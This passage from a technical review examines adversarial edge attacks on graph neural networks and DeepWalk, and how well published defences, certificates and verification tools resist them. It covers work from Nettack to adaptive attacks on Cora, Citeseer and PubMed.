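$$LN(u,v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_u+1)(\tilde d_v+1)}}\left(-\sum_i p_{ui}\log p_{vi}\right)$$

where $\tilde d$ is the degree with the self-loop and $p_{ui}$ is the probability that a GCN assigns to class $i$ for node $u$. The fraction is the weight that the new edge would have in a GCN. The sum is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which is largest when the GCN is confident that $u$ and $v$ belong to different classes.

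Suppose there are two classes and the GCN gives the target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Leaving out the target's own degree, which is the same for every candidate, the scores are:

| New neighbour's probabilities | Its edges | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 2.083 | 1.203 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 10 | 2.083 | 0.601 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.400 |

A low degree doubles the score of a confident node, but it doesn't make up for the uncertainty of the third one.

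Fang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph, adding as many edges to each as it originally had. When they added the edges with the most noise, a fixed GCN misclassified 74.7% of the targets on Cora, 62.2% on Citeseer and 90.7% on PubMed. With Nettack, it misclassified 90.4%, 83.4% and 96.8%. These figures include targets that the GCN would have misclassified without an attack. Two properties of an edge therefore account for much, but not all, of an attack's success.

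A second version uses noise only to make a shortlist and then picks edges from it by their effect on the GCN's prediction. For a Cora paper with four edges, the shortlist has 20 of the 2,480 possible new neighbours. This version reached 93.6% on Cora, so the shortlist seems to contain most of the edges an attacker needs.

The new neighbours the attack chose had an average of 1.66 edges on Cora, 1.60 on Citeseer and 1.15 on PubMed, compared with 4.08, 3.48 and 4.50 for all nodes. None of them belonged to the target's class on Cora or PubMed, and 1% did on Citeseer. The GCN's average confidence in its predictions for these neighbours was above 99% on Cora and PubMed and about 75% on Citeseer.

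On Cora, only 31% of the new neighbours belonged to the class that the GCN ranks second for the target, although an attacker might be expected to push the target towards that class. This is still nearly twice the 17% that an even choice among the six wrong classes would give. On PubMed, which has only two wrong classes, the share was 89%.

These measurements are partly circular, because the shortlist is already weighted towards low-degree nodes that the GCN confidently assigns to other classes. Nettack has no such shortlist, so Zhu and colleagues' results are better evidence that attacks tend to choose low-degree nodes. Fang and colleagues also studied only added edges, and only on homophilous graphs.

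For one paper in the Cora citation network, adding the best single edge lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.32, adding the best pair lowered it by 0.45, and adding the best three lowered it by 0.47. The best pair consisted of the two best single edges, so choosing one edge at a time would have found the same pair.

### Rank and distance to labelled nodes

Some defences assume that attacks detectably change the singular values of the adjacency matrix. Zhu and colleagues describe two such defences. GCN-SVD replaces the matrix with a low-rank approximation, and Pro-GNN searches for a low-rank, sparse graph that joins similar nodes.

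For example, a graph might have two groups of four nodes, with a self-loop on every node and an edge between every pair in the same group. Its adjacency matrix has only two distinct rows, so its rank is 2, and its non-zero singular values are both 4. Adding one edge between the groups raises the rank to 4, with singular values of 4.30, 3.79, 0.79 and 0.70. If a defender rebuilds the matrix from only the two largest, the new edge's entry falls from 1 to 0.45, while entries for edges between nodes that the new edge doesn't touch fall only to 0.98.

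However, this trace doesn't distinguish an attack from other irregularities. A random edge between the groups would have the same effect, and removing an edge within a group also raises the rank to 4. Real graphs don't have such a perfect pattern even before an attack. The adjacency matrix of the six-node example has full rank both with and without the edge $t$–$r$. A useful measurement therefore has to compare an attack with the same number of random changes. A spectral trace of the general attack on DeepWalk would not be surprising, because the attack selects edges that should increase the singular values that the embedding discards.

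Distance to the labelled nodes matters mainly for poisoning. In a two-layer GCN, an edge can affect the training loss directly only if at least one of its ends is within two hops of a labelled node. Edges near those nodes are therefore more useful to an attack such as Meta-Self, which does most of its damage through the learned weights. Here too, the baseline from random choice is high. If 10% of the nodes have labels, 19% of random node pairs include a labelled node, and many more have one nearby.

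### Models, attacks or benchmarks

The results on FB100 suggest that the class pattern depends on the model's predictions. Every edge the attack chose reduced homophily when measured with the GCN's predicted classes, but only half did when measured with the true classes. On the citation graphs, the two measures agree because the GCN's predictions are usually right, so the pattern looks like a property of the data.

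The edge changes that move a model's output most also depend on its filter. Zhang and colleagues tested their formulas on a synthetic graph with two communities, where nodes tended to have similar features within a community and different features across communities. With the same graph, features and number of changed edges, the pattern of changes that moved the output most differed between the plain adjacency filter and the Laplacian, as the formulas predict. The experiment measured how much the output moved, not whether predictions flipped.

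The effects of the attack algorithm are harder to separate from those of the model. Wu and colleagues found that four attacks favoured similar edges, but all four used a GCN or a simplified version of one to choose them. Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepWalk provides better evidence. The attack used neither words nor classes, yet it placed almost all of its top-ranked new edges between two research fields. The preference for edges between communities therefore isn't limited to GCNs. It probably arises whenever a method that relies on homophily is applied to a graph with high homophily. The evidence for a preference for low-degree neighbours is narrower and comes mostly from edges added to fool a GCN.

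### Whether a flipped prediction is an error

All these studies assume that a node keeps its true class when an attacker changes its edges. Preserving the graph's degree distribution doesn't guarantee this. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly swapping the ends of two random edges can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree.

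They tested the assumption on graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a random process with known probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Give each node one of two classes by a fair coin toss.
2. Draw the node's features from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class. The distance between the two means is $K$ standard deviations, so a larger $K$ makes the features more informative.
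3. Join each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they have the same class and $q$ if they don't.

Because the probabilities are known, we can calculate a new node's most likely class from its features, its edges and the classes of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier always picks this class, and no other classifier can be more accurate on average.

Gosch and colleagues used 1,000 nodes, with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$ to match Cora. A node then has about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other. If $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of neighbours in the two classes, the log-odds of class 1 are approximately

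$$(n_1-n_0)\log\frac{p}{q} + \text{the evidence from the features}$$

With these settings, each edge is worth $\log 4.2$, or 1.435. The features add $K^2/2$ on average in favour of the correct class, which is only 0.5 when $K=1$. A node with three neighbours of its own class and average features therefore starts at 4.81. Adding three neighbours of the other class lowers this to 0.50, and a fourth lowers it to −0.93. The other class is then more likely, so changing the prediction is correct.

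Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens by connecting test nodes to nodes of the other class and checking whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. In the table, $d$ is the target's original degree, and the first row gives the best possible accuracy without edges.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
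| Class changes after 1 edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 4 edges | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| After $d$ edges | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| After $d+2$ edges | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

On these graphs, an attacker who uses all of Nettack's original budget of $d+2$ on edges to the other class usually changes the node's most likely class, unless the features are very informative. A prediction that flips under such an attack is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model. A flip after a one-edge attack is much stronger evidence, because a single edge changed the most likely class for at most about one node in seven, even at $K=0.1$, the least informative setting. If real citation graphs behave similarly, most of the one-edge flips that Chen and colleagues found on Cora are real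 errors.

### Over-robustness

A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its prediction after the most likely class has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. They measure it as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the Bayes classifier changes its prediction. For example, if a model keeps its label for a node through four added edges, but that label is the most likely one only through the first three, a quarter of the model's robustness is over-robustness. They calculate the published figures from averages over all test nodes, with each node's number of added edges divided by its degree.

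With a budget equal to the target's degree and $K=0.5$, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack, which connects the target to nodes of the other class whose features are closest to its own. With Nettack, the share was 11.4%. The other graph networks tested were also over-robust.

The usual measure of robustness can mislead. A network that ignores the edges counts as perfectly robust because no edge change can flip its predictions. But at $K=0.1$, even the best classifier that uses only features is right just 50.8% of the time, and 43% of this network's robustness under the weak attack was over-robustness.

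A GCN can be both too fragile and too robust because it uses neighbours' features but not their known classes. The Bayes classifier gives every neighbour from the other class the same weight, but in a GCN such a neighbour counts heavily against the target's class if its features are very different from the target's, and may even support that class if they are similar. Attacks search for neighbours with very different features, which fits the low Jaccard scores that Wu and colleagues found. When Gosch and colleagues combined the GCN with label propagation, which uses the known classes, over-robustness at $K=0.5$ fell from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of test accuracy.

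They also prove that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when a model classifies a newly added node. The Bayes classifier is optimal for both if robustness means changing the prediction exactly when the most likely class changes. They don't prove that a GCN can represent that classifier.

On real graphs, nobody knows the probabilities that produced the edges, so there is no Bayes classifier to compare with. Gosch and colleagues could only run the weak attack on Cora-ML and count how many edge changes a GCN withstood. Half of the nodes with a single edge kept their predicted class through more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant quarter of predictions are over-robust and that the least resistant quarter account for the GCN's known vulnerability. In the exhaustive test on Cora, by contrast, one well-chosen edge changed the prediction for about four in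 five nodes, which shows how much the result depends on which edge the attacker adds.

The percentages in the table may not carry over to citation graphs either. The synthetic graphs have two classes of equal size, while Cora has seven of different sizes. The synthetic graphs also have normally distributed features instead of features that record words, and their edges are independent of each other. It is also unclear which value of $K$ would best represent a real paper's words.

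Even on the synthetic graphs, "the true class changes" means only that another class becomes the best guess given the edited graph. The node keeps the class it was randomly assigned before the edges were edited. Similarly, a paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds four false citations to it. If a classifier then changes its prediction, it is wrong about the paper, even if the new prediction is reasonable given the citations. But when a class depends on the connections themselves, as with membership of a social group, real changes to a person's connections can change the correct answer.

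## Experiments that change the model or the graph to resist attack

Researchers can also use a defence to test an explanation of why attacks work. If a GCN misclassifies nodes because an attacker connected them to dissimilar ones, deleting edges between dissimilar nodes should restore the correct predictions. But a defence that stops Nettack only shows that Nettack's edges have the property the defence targets. Other harmful edges may lack that property, and finding them requires an adaptive attack, one designed against the defence being tested.

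### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues, who found that attacks tend to connect papers with no words in common, first tested whether a GCN could learn to ignore such edges. They took the Cora-ML paper that the GCN classified correctly with the highest confidence and attacked it with Nettack. The GCN then misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. An ordinary GCN can't adjust its edge weights, so they made the weights trainable and retrained the model on the attacked graph. The new model classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges between papers that shared no words.

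That result is for one node, and trainable edge weights add many parameters. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with a simple filter that, before training, deletes every edge between two papers with a Jaccard index of zero. They tested it on 40 targets per graph and retrained the GCN after each attack. JSMA is a gradient attack borrowed from image classification. IG-JSMA, their own version, averages the gradient over several steps between an absent edge and a present one. The table shows the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly.

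| Attack | Cora-ML, no filter | Cora-ML, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

The filter barely changed accuracy on clean graphs. Excluding runs with unusually low accuracy, it went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. The filter added less than eight seconds to training.

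However, the recovery was incomplete. On Cora-ML the targets had an average margin of 0.693 before the attack. Nettack lowered it to −0.839, and the filter brought it back only to 0.242. A filter can't restore edges that an attacker has deleted, and this one keeps any added edge between nodes that share even one word.

The defence helped against all four attacks, so Wu and colleagues describe it as independent of the attack. But none of the attacks took the filter into account, and avoiding it looks easy. If every paper contained 20 words drawn at random from Cora's dictionary of 1,433, about a quarter of all pairs would share at least one word, leaving an attacker roughly 670 possible new neighbours for each target. Real papers use some words much more often than others, so the true number is probably higher.

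The filter also depends on the target having informative features. In the six-node example, $t$ has a feature of 0, so it is no more similar to its blue neighbour $a$ than to the red node $r$, and similarity can't determine which of the two edges to delete. Wu and colleagues didn't test the filter on PolBlogs, where nodes have no features.

### Attacks designed for each defence

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes a much harder test. Before running any experiments, the researchers sorted 49 published defences by type and selected seven, usually the most cited of each type. They designed attacks against each of the seven, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

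| Defence | What it does | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
| GCN-SVD | Replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation | Prefers edges that survive the approximation |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a new graph while training the model | Trains several copies of the model and uses a random one at each step |
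| GNNGuard | Lowers the weight of edges between dissimilar vectors in each layer | Computes gradients even for edges below the cut-off |
| RGCN | Gives each node a mean and a variance, and plays down uncertain features | Needs only an ordinary gradient attack |
| GRAND | Trains on copies of the graph with randomly deleted features | Fixes the random choices and starts from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted sum with a smooth median | Measures distances to all nodes, not just neighbours |

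The tests used Citeseer and Cora ML. Cora ML has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, the same size as the graph that Cui and colleagues call Cora. The researchers tuned every defence, and a plain GCN for comparison, to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the unattacked graphs.

The most effective attack on single nodes was also the simplest. It tests every possible edge change at the target or one of its neighbours against the defended model, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Because it uses neither a surrogate nor gradients, it adapts automatically to any defence. With budgets of up to twice the target's degree, the single-node attacks flipped the predictions for almost all targets.

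To attack whole graphs, the researchers used PGD, Meta-Self's method of differentiating through training, and Meta-PGD, their combination of the two. They compared these with non-adaptive attacks, where the attacker chooses the changes using an ordinary GCN and then applies them to the defended model. They summarised the results by plotting accuracy against the number of changed edges and measuring the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. On this scale, 0% means no better than that network and 100% means perfect accuracy. For single-node attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

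These robustness scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The whole-graph score counts only accuracy above that of the edge-free network, so a 40% lower score doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points.

Under the strongest attack at each budget, almost half of the defences did worse than a plain, tuned GCN, and most of the others were not meaningfully different from it. GRAND and the Soft Median model kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. (The second model is called Soft-Medoid-GCN where this result is reported, but the list of tested models includes only the Soft Median.) GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora, so even these advantages depend on the graph.

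The first working adaptive attack on the Jaccard filter took about half an hour to develop. The filter's failure means that an edge can be harmful even when its two nodes have words similar enough to pass the filter. Without the filter, Nettack picks edges between nodes with dissimilar words, but enough damaging edges remain when those are unavailable. This is consistent with the finding that attacks on citation graphs reduce homophily, since two papers from different fields can easily share a word.

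Adaptive attacks also relied on different changes to the graph, with edge deletions disproportionately useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median model. Deletions are weak against a plain GCN, and an attacker has better options there, but they become relatively more useful when a defence limits the effect of new edges.

An attacker may not know that a filter exists, so results against non-adaptive attacks still have some practical value. The researchers acknowledge this and published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Passing that test is only weak evidence that a defence is robust, because the adaptive attack was the strongest in 15 of 16 comparisons, and GCN-SVD would have partly passed a version of the test that left out the graphs designed to attack it.

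### Rebuilding the graph at low rank

GCN-SVD, a defence from 2020, uses the singular value decomposition to rebuild the adjacency matrix from only its strongest patterns. The idea came from observing that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weak patterns, which GCN-SVD discards.

Other edges don't affect the weak patterns, though. For example, a graph whose only edges join one central node to nine others has an adjacency matrix of rank 2. If an attacker joins two of the outer nodes, the rank rises to 4, and rebuilding the matrix from its two strongest patterns lowers the new edge's entry from 1 to 0.22. But if the attacker joins a tenth outer node to the centre, the rank stays at 2 and the new edge's entry stays at 1 after rebuilding.

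The adaptive attack on GCN-SVD looks for edges of the second kind. Let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be the eigenvectors that the defence keeps. The projection onto them is $P = \sum_k v_k v_k^\top$, and its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ measures how much of a change at node $i$ survives. The attack gives each possible edge the weight

$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

and multiplies the edge's estimated effect by it. This also avoids differentiating through the decomposition, whose gradients are unstable. The eigenvectors of a real graph usually have a few large entries, so changes involving a few nodes survive almost intact. Connecting nodes to high-degree nodes turned out to be particularly effective.

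According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, changing 2% of the edges in Cora, about 100, reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to below 24%. At the somewhat larger budgets used for the main comparison, accuracy fell to 24% in one whole-graph setting and 9% in the other. Random guessing among seven classes would be right about 14% of the time. The plain GCN did far better, so the defence created a new weakness.

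The original evaluation of GCN-SVD included an adaptive attack, which replaced the strongest patterns in Nettack's changes with those of the clean graph. This produced a matrix of fractional edge weights instead of a set of added and deleted edges, and it did less damage than the later attack. Testing a defense against only one adaptive attack can therefore overstate its robustness if a stronger attack exists.

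The low-rank explanation has the least support of those tested. The edges Nettack prefers disturb the weak patterns, but that disturbance isn't what makes an edge harmful.

### Limiting the influence of extreme neighbours

Because a weighted sum has a low breakdown point, Chen and colleagues proposed a median or trimmed mean instead. The Soft Medoid and Soft Median rest on the same idea, but their smoothness makes them easier to train. The Soft Median first finds the ordinary median of the inputs in each dimension. It then gives input $v$ a weight proportional to

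$$\exp\left(-\frac{c_v}{T}\right)$$

where $c_v$ is the distance from the vector of $v$ to the median and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives distant inputs almost no weight, while a very high one turns the result into an ordinary mean. The full model also multiplies by the edge weights and adjusts the distance for the number of features.

The table shows the difference in the six-node example when $t$ has edges to $a$, $b$ and $c$. It covers one round of combining inputs, with equal edge weights and $T=1$.

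| Inputs | Mean | Median | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$, $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 |
| With $r$ added | 0.40 | 1 | 0.82 |
| With $r$ and $s$ added | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

One red node nearly halves the mean but leaves the median unchanged. Two red nodes lower the median by 0.50, almost as much as the mean's 0.58, though the median stays further above zero. If $t$ has only its original edge to $a$, adding $r$ gives the inputs 0, +1 and −1, and all three summaries are 0. A robust summary needs a majority of uncorrupted inputs, so it gives little protection to a node with one edge.

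The re-evaluation attacked the Soft Median but not the median, trimmed mean or Soft Medoid models, which its survey puts in the same category. The Soft Median had already faced some adaptive attacks in its original paper, which ran gradient attacks directly on the defended model. Better attacks lowered the Soft Median's robustness further but didn't remove its advantage in every case.

This fits the idea that extreme neighbours are part of the problem, but the test doesn't isolate the summing step. Soft-Median-GDC also replaces the adjacency matrix with weights from personalised PageRank, keeping the 64 largest for each node. These weights measure how often a random walk visits each other node if it keeps returning to its starting node. A paper with four citations can therefore have many more than four inputs, which could protect it even with an ordinary mean. Comparing two models that use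 the same PageRank weights, only one of which uses the Soft Median, would separate the two effects.

### Adversarial training

The defences so far change the graph or the way a model combines neighbours. Adversarial training instead tries to find better learned weights. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'}\ \mathcal L(\theta, A')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A'$ is any graph within the budget. In each round, an attack such as PGD searches for the edge changes that raise the loss most, and a training step then lowers the loss on the changed graph. If the vulnerability comes from what the model learns on clean data, this should reduce it. The possible gain is limited in a plain GCN, because training can change how the model uses features but not how much weight it gives to an edge.

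*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* leaves adversarial training out for three reasons:

- The method needs a clean graph to start from. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the defender would train the model to be stable around the wrong graph, which could reinforce the attack.
- An adaptive poisoning attack would have to differentiate through a training process that itself contains many attacks, which takes a lot of computation.
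- It was unclear whether adversarial training worked for edge changes at all. The gains reported until then came from additional techniques such as self-training.

In self-training, a model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and then trains on those predictions as if they were true labels. In the transductive setting, those nodes include the test nodes, so a model can look robust just by memorizing the predictions it made on the clean graph.

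*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* avoids this problem by moving to the inductive setting, and reports that adversarial training is effective there, particularly for models that can learn how much weight to give to nodes at different distances. This suggests that a GCN's fixed edge weights are part of its weakness, which fits the small experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a GCN with trainable edge weights recovered from an attack.

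### A defence from 2026

Some evaluations still don't use adaptive attacks. Cui and colleagues tested their 2026 defence, GJDNet, against Nettack, random changes and the min-max attack, but didn't adapt any of them to the new model. GJDNet divides the features into several groups, filters neighbours separately in each group, and then surrounds each class with a sphere. It can decline to classify a node that lies outside every sphere.

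The table gives accuracy after the min-max attack changed a given share of edges. SimPGCN, an older defence, adds a second graph that connects nodes with similar features.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, 5% | Cora, 25% | PubMed, clean | PubMed, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.3% | 82.5% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 62.5% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 83.0% | 74.2% | 86.1% | 62.7% |
| GCN-SVD | 82.7% | 81.8% | 74.1% | 85.7% | 62.9% |
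| SimPGCN | 82.9% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| GJDNet | 85.6% | 85.5% | 77.7% | 88.2% | 68.0% |

GJDNet was 3.8 points more accurate than the GCN on Cora after an attack changed 25% of the edges, but it was already 2.4 points ahead on the clean graph. More than half of its lead under attack therefore came from higher accuracy in general rather than resistance.

The attack was also weak, so a model's stability under it is poor evidence that the model would withstand a strong one. Changing 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 0.7 points. When Xu and colleagues introduced the min-max attack, changing the same share of edges lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by about 8 points with fixed weights and 12 with retraining. The studies used different versions of the graph and different settings, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

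An adaptive attacker could start with nodes that have few neighbours, because GJDNet switches off its neighbour filter where there are too few to give reliable statistics. In Cui and colleagues' tests of the settings, the best cut-off on Cora was seven neighbours, while the average Cora node has about four. That cut-off would leave the filter off for most nodes, including the low-degree ones that are easiest to attack.

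The older defences did no better here than in the adaptive tests. After the largest attack, Jaccard-GCN and GCN-SVD were within half a point of the plain GCN on both graphs. The filter that protected more than half of Nettack's targets therefore did almost nothing against a different attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade it.

On PubMed, SimPGCN lost 10 points while the GCN lost 23. SimPGCN builds its second graph from the features, so an attacker who changes only edges can't alter it. This is some evidence that a model is more robust when it has information the attacker can't change, although an attack designed for SimPGCN might narrow the gap. On Cora, SimPGCN was only about one point ahead of the GCN after the largest attack.

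### Certificates from random edge changes

A failed attack doesn't prove that a prediction is safe, but a certificate proves that no change within a given budget can alter it. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, obtained one with randomised smoothing, which works for any classifier:

1. Take the pairs of nodes that the attacker is able to change. Keep each pair as it is with probability $\beta$, and otherwise add the missing edge or delete the existing one.
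2. Run the classifier on the resulting noisy graph and record the predicted class of the target.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the class with the most votes.

The certificate works because adding noise to the clean graph or the attacked graph can produce the same noisy graph, but with different probabilities. Suppose the attacker changes whether one pair of nodes is connected. That pair is in its original state with probability $\beta$ in noisy versions of the clean graph and $1-\beta$ in noisy versions of the attacked graph. All other pairs have the same probabilities in both cases.

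Let $p$ be the share of votes for the correct class on the clean graph. To find the worst case, assume that these votes come, as far as possible, from noisy graphs that become rarer after the attack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other classifier with the same $p$ would lose more votes. If $p$ is greater than $\beta$ and $\beta$ is greater than 1/2, the share of votes left after the attack is at least

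$$(1-\beta) + (p-\beta)\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.9$ and $p=0.97$, this comes to $0.1 + 0.07\times 9 = 0.73$. The correct class keeps its majority, so no single change can alter the prediction. With $p=0.93$, the result is 0.37, which is too low for a certificate.

For $k$ changed pairs, the same argument sorts the noisy graphs by how many of those pairs are in their original state. From the clean graph, exactly $j$ of them are with probability

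$$\binom{k}{j}\beta^j(1-\beta)^{k-j}$$

and from the attacked graph, $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ trade places. The certified size is the largest $k$ for which the correct class is still sure to win. If all the remaining votes could go to one rival, the correct class needs these shares at $\beta=0.9$:

| Changed pairs | Votes needed | Noisy graphs needed if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 155 |
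| 2 | 99.4% | About 1,400 |
| 3 | 99.93% | About 12,900 |

The last column accounts for the defender having to estimate $p$ from a sample. It assumes seven classes and a 99.9% confidence level, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger budget from the same vote shares and noise without making assumptions about the classifier.

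On Cora, their smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 55% for five changed edges, 50% for ten and 49% for fifteen. At least these shares of nodes are classified correctly and, at the chosen confidence level, would remain so under any attack that changes no more than that number of edges. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that adding one edge could change an ordinary GCN's prediction at about four in five nodes.

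However, Kipf and Welling's ordinary GCN correctly classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers, 26 points above the smoothed model's certified accuracy for five changes. The gap exists partly because the smoothed model misclassifies some nodes even without an attack, and partly because it classifies others correctly but with too few votes for a certificate. The two studies may also have used different test papers.

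A network that uses only the words in each paper got 55.1% accuracy on the same benchmark. Since it ignores edges, its certified accuracy is also 55.1% for any number of edge changes. On these figures, smoothing has no advantage over ignoring the graph if the attacker can change five edges.

The amount of noise required may explain this. Certifying fifteen changes at $\beta=0.9$ would take trillions of noisy graphs, so the noise has to be much heavier. At $\beta=0.7$, the correct class needs 99.94% of the votes, which is feasible. But if the noise applies to the target's own pairs, it deletes about 30% of a Cora paper's real citations and adds around 810 false ones. The edges of a paper with four citations can then provide little evidence, so a classifier that still votes almost unanimously must rely on something else.

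A certificate can also cover too many edge changes. On the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, adding more edges to a node than it originally had often changed its most likely class. If a paper's class depends on its citations in the same way, a guarantee that a paper with four citations keeps its predicted label after fifteen changes may certify over-robustness, where the model keeps its prediction even though the correct class has changed.

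### Exact verification

Smoothing gives a weak guarantee partly because it treats the classifier as unknown. Exact verification uses the model's weights to determine whether any permitted change flips a prediction. If only one edge can change, it is enough to test every possible change, as Chen and colleagues did. A Cora node has 2,707 possible single changes to its own edges, but about 3.7 million pairs of changes and 3.3 billion sets of three.

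*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool, RobLight, that avoids checking most of these combinations. RobLight marks every edge the attacker could change as unknown, then works through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper limit for each number. These limits hold whichever unknown edges are present. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit for every other class, the attacker can't change the prediction. Otherwise, RobLight picks an unknown edge and repeats the calculation twice, once with the edge and once without it.

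Tight limits greatly reduce searching. Suppose a node adds up five neighbours that each contribute at least 1, and the attacker can delete two edges. A limit that ignores the attacker's budget would allow the sum to fall to 0, but at least three neighbours must remain, so the sum is at least 3. If no other class can score more than 2, the tool can prove that the prediction won't change without examining any deletions. When it does search, it starts with the edges closest to the target, which usually matter most.

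The search can still take exponentially long because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Lu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each node. The largest graphs in their node classification tests were Cora, with 2,708 nodes, and a version of Citeseer with 3,312. They report that RobLight performs significantly better than earlier tools, which turn the problem into equations for a general-purpose solver and can handle only very small networks, such as ones with three layers.

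These graphs are far smaller than the 2.5-million-node graph on which the PR-BCD attack has been run. RobLight also verifies networks that combine neighbours by a sum, a mean or a maximum and give the node's own vector separate weights. In a GCN, the edge weights depend on the degrees of the nodes at both ends, so RobLight would need new bounds.

### Defences for DeepWalk

All of these experiments tested graph neural networks, so there is very little evidence about how to protect DeepWalk. Some of the defences have no direct equivalent for DeepWalk. For example, DeepWalk doesn't combine the features of neighbours, so a defence that combines them with a median can't be applied to it.

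DeepWalk's behaviour gives another reason to doubt the low-rank defence. DeepWalk already compresses its matrix into a limited number of patterns, much as GCN-SVD does with the adjacency matrix, but Nettack still cut the share of targets that DeepWalk classified correctly on Cora-ML from 82% to 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepWalk compresses the logarithm of random-walk statistics rather than the edges themselves.

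A feature filter would be easy to add, since it changes the graph before training begins. It might help DeepWalk more than a GCN because it uses the papers' words, which DeepWalk otherwise ignores. But the adaptive attack on the filter would work in the same way, by choosing papers that share a word with the target.

Randomised smoothing also applies to DeepWalk in principle, if the whole process of sampling walks, learning embeddings and fitting a classifier is treated as one function. Each noisy graph would then need a new embedding. At $\beta=0.9$, certifying one change at one target would take at least 155 training runs, and more if random variation between runs made any votes disagree. Applying the noise to the whole graph would let all targets share the same runs, but it would add about 367,000 false edges to Cora's 5,429 real ones.

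Another option is to use a more stable embedding method, such as node2vec. The evidence that node2vec is more stable than DeepWalk comes from community detection, though, so it doesn't show that a node2vec classifier would resist an attacker who chooses edge changes to make it misclassify a particular node.

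## Evidence from real networks and working systems

In a citation benchmark, the attacker may connect any two papers, and nobody gains when a model puts a paper in the wrong field. Spammers and fraudsters gain from wrong predictions, but they can't change a network however they like.

People change edges for gain, and Bojchevski and Günnemann give link spam and fake followers as examples. Neither practice is evidence of an attack on a GCN or DeepWalk. Link spammers build web pages that link to a page they want to promote, because search engines treat links as a sign of quality. Their target is search rankings, and researchers published TrustRank, a method for combating web spam, in 2004, ten years before DeepWalk. Fake followers are accounts created to follow another account, and they can serve their purpose by making that account look popular to people.

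### Malicious domains in telecoms traffic

Some malware contacts its operator through domain names that keep changing. The malware generates many names and looks up each one, but the operator registers only a few, so many of an infected computer's lookups fail. Pleiades, a commercially deployed detection system, builds a graph from failed lookups, with an edge between each computer and each unregistered name it looked up. It groups names that the same computers looked up, and a classifier then assigns each group to a malware family using features such as the names' length and letters.

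Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, attacked their own reimplementation of Pleiades rather than the live system. They used twelve days of real traffic recorded at a large US telecoms company in December 2016. The traffic averaged 262,000 computers and 1.8 million unregistered domain names a day.

They grouped the names in three ways: with the SVD (as in the original Pleiades), with community detection and with node2vec. Their version of node2vec chose each step of a walk uniformly at random, as DeepWalk does, so this part of the study is close to a test of DeepWalk.

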